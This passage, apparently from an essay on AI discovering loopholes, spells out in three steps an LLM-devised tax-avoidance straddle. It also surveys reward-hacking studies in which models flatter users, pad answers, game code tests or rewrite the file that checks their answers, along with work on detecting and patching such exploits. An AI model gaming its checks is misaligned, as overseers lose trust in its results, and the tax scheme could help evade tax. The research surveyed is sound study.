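One of o1-preview's 11 successes appears to be new. It combines a common trust fund, which passes its gains and losses on to its participants, with a straddle, a pair of bets in which one gains what the other loses. Suppose the taxpayer holds 90 percent of the fund and each bet moves by $100.

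1. The fund closes the losing bet, and the taxpayer receives $90 of the loss.
2. The other participants pay in more money, which reduces the taxpayer's share to 10 percent.
3. Later in the same tax year, the fund closes the winning bet, and the taxpayer receives only $10 of the gain.

The taxpayer can now deduct a net loss of $80, although the two bets together lost nothing. The other participants have $80 of taxable gain, so the plan saves tax overall only if they pay a lower rate. Congress restricted straddles long ago, but closing both bets in the same year avoids those restrictions.

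The researchers have since become less impressed with the plan. In an article excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *ChatGPT Generates a Novel Tax Strategy*, they say it would probably lose in court and that taxpayers would probably have to report it, though they still call it a "wake-up call". A plan can meet every technical condition and still fail for lack of economic substance, as Evelyn Gregory's did. Both models that wrote strategies date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of what current systems can do.

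A strategy can be worth selling even if it loses in court. Blair-Stanek and colleagues point out that people who disclose a strategy may avoid penalties if it has a "reasonable basis" in the law, even if it is wrong, and that people who use such strategies hope not to be audited.

Bhattacharya (2025) added an opponent in *Discovering and Detecting Tax Avoidance Using Natural Language Processing and Coevolutionary Algorithms*, a thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. One language model, the planner, designed transactions to reduce both tax and suspicion, while another, the auditor, wrote patterns for detecting avoidance, and each adapted to the other. Working on a known partnership scheme called iBOB, the planner repeatedly found the scheme, along with variants that worked better than the known ones, and the auditor's patterns became more specific in response. Avoidance and enforcement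 alternated, much as Kane's theory would predict. But the auditor could only look for suspicious transactions, whereas the IRS could change the rule itself, as it did with the charitable credits.

### Whether closing one exploit closes its neighbours

Training with rewards seems to make language models more likely to exploit flaws in a task. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared DeepSeek-V3 with R1-Zero, a version of the same model trained this way, on identical tasks. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, reports exploit rates of 0.6 percent for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9 percent for R1-Zero. It describes the comparison as suggestive because only one family of models was tested, under one procedure.

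Developers could stop patching fairly soon if training against one exploit also removed similar ones. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) found that it does when the exploits are alike. The study trained one model to exploit scoring systems and another, the auditor, to catch it. The exploits were flattering the user, padding answers, and gaming code tests. An auditor trained on either flattery or padding could recognise the other with a score of 0.75 to 0.77, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Between code gaming and the other two exploits, the score was only 0.55 to 0.62. When the researchers used the auditor to reduce exploits in training, the benefit also carried over more between flattery and padding than between either of them and code gaming.

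Exploits transferred to new tasks more easily than the defence did. Training a model on flattery alone raised its rate of code gaming from 4.2 to 28.3 percent. SocioHack reported a similar result. The best model trained only on the real rules found over 15 percentage points more of the planted loopholes than models trained directly on the planted systems.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) describes a way to confine an exploit to training. The researchers told two small models during training that they could cheat by rewriting the file that checked their answers, and the models did so almost every time. Once the researchers removed that instruction, the models almost never cheated.

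In other studies the defence failed to generalise. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) trained models on counselling and creative writing, using another model to score the answers. Retraining the scorer on known exploits did not prevent new hacking. Penalties that the researchers kept updating during training worked better, but they can respond only after an exploit has begun to appear in the answers. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) found that training a model's general character first did not stop it from learning to cheat on programming tasks that rewarded cheating.

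Patching has also ended in at least one case. The developers of a language model called MiMo trained it to repair faulty software, but it could pass the tests by finding an existing solution instead of working one out. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes how they set a separate "hack agent" to look for ways to cheat. The agent found many that the developers had never seen in training. They closed these and kept rerunning the agent, closing what it found, until it could find no more in any of the training environments, though a more capable agent might still find one.

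This success is probably due in part to the kind of flaw involved. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes a badly chosen reward from a reasonable reward in an environment with loopholes, while noting that the two overlap. Developers can fix the second kind of flaw by removing a file or blocking a website. In counselling, the score itself is flawed, because nobody has a complete definition of good advice. This distinction is close to Yudkowsky's between simple and rich domains, and most law, like counselling, is a rich domain.

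### Testing draft laws

The same search could help the people who write rules. Before publishing a draft rule, a ministry could reward a model for finding profitable plans under it, then read the results. Liu and colleagues suggest this use and stress that an expert would have to check every result.

The example from American drug patents looks promising. The first patch in that run stopped brand-name manufacturers from repeatedly delaying a cheaper rival by 30 months, as Congress did in 2003. The next patches restricted paying rivals to stay off the market, a practice the Supreme Court opened to antitrust challenge in 2013. Later patches resembled bills that Congress still has not passed. But the model had probably read about this history, so a law on a new subject would be a harder test.

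Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025), in *Can AI Expose Tax Loopholes?*, used a different method, which translates laws into code and has a program search possible company structures. They compared structures that earned the same revenue in the same four countries. If the tax rules worked evenly, these should have kept about the same profit after tax, but a few kept far more. The researchers then checked which provisions those few relied on unusually often and found two Dutch ones, which together formed part of the "Dutch sandwich", a scheme that multinationals used for years to route profits to Bermuda. Because the method finds loopholes by their effect, it does not need a description of the trick in advance. However, somebody has to translate the law, and this model covered only a handful of provisions and a scheme that was already famous.

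If governments and taxpayers both have such tools, mistakes will cost them different amounts. A ministry has to pay an expert to examine each suspected loophole. If each one takes nine hours and the expert charges $1,000 an hour, as many American tax lawyers do, checking 100 would cost about $900,000. That would be a small expense for a national tax reform but far too much for an ordinance on shopping bags. A promoter of tax plans needs only one that clients will buy, and the clients bear most of the loss if it fails.

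Governments have an advantage because they can use a model to test a draft rule in private before taxpayers see it. If taxpayers later run the same model, many of the loopholes it can find will already be closed. Researchers can also choose whom to help. Blair-Stanek and colleagues gave all 36 of their strategies to researchers at the IRS and published only five, partly to keep the rest from people who want to build tools for taxpayers.

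That advantage fades because laws last much longer than models. A law that passes a test with the best model of 2026 will have to withstand much stronger ones by 2030. A government would have to repeat the test with each new generation of models and be able to act quickly on the results. An agency that can issue a regulation within months, or a court that can apply an anti-avoidance standard, is better placed to do this than a legislature that has to pass a new law.

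A loophole may also stay open after someone finds it. Congress has known about the carried interest loophole for years and has not closed it. A lobbyist could use the same software to test an exemption before offering it to legislators, and choose the wording that looks harmless but is worth the most to clients.
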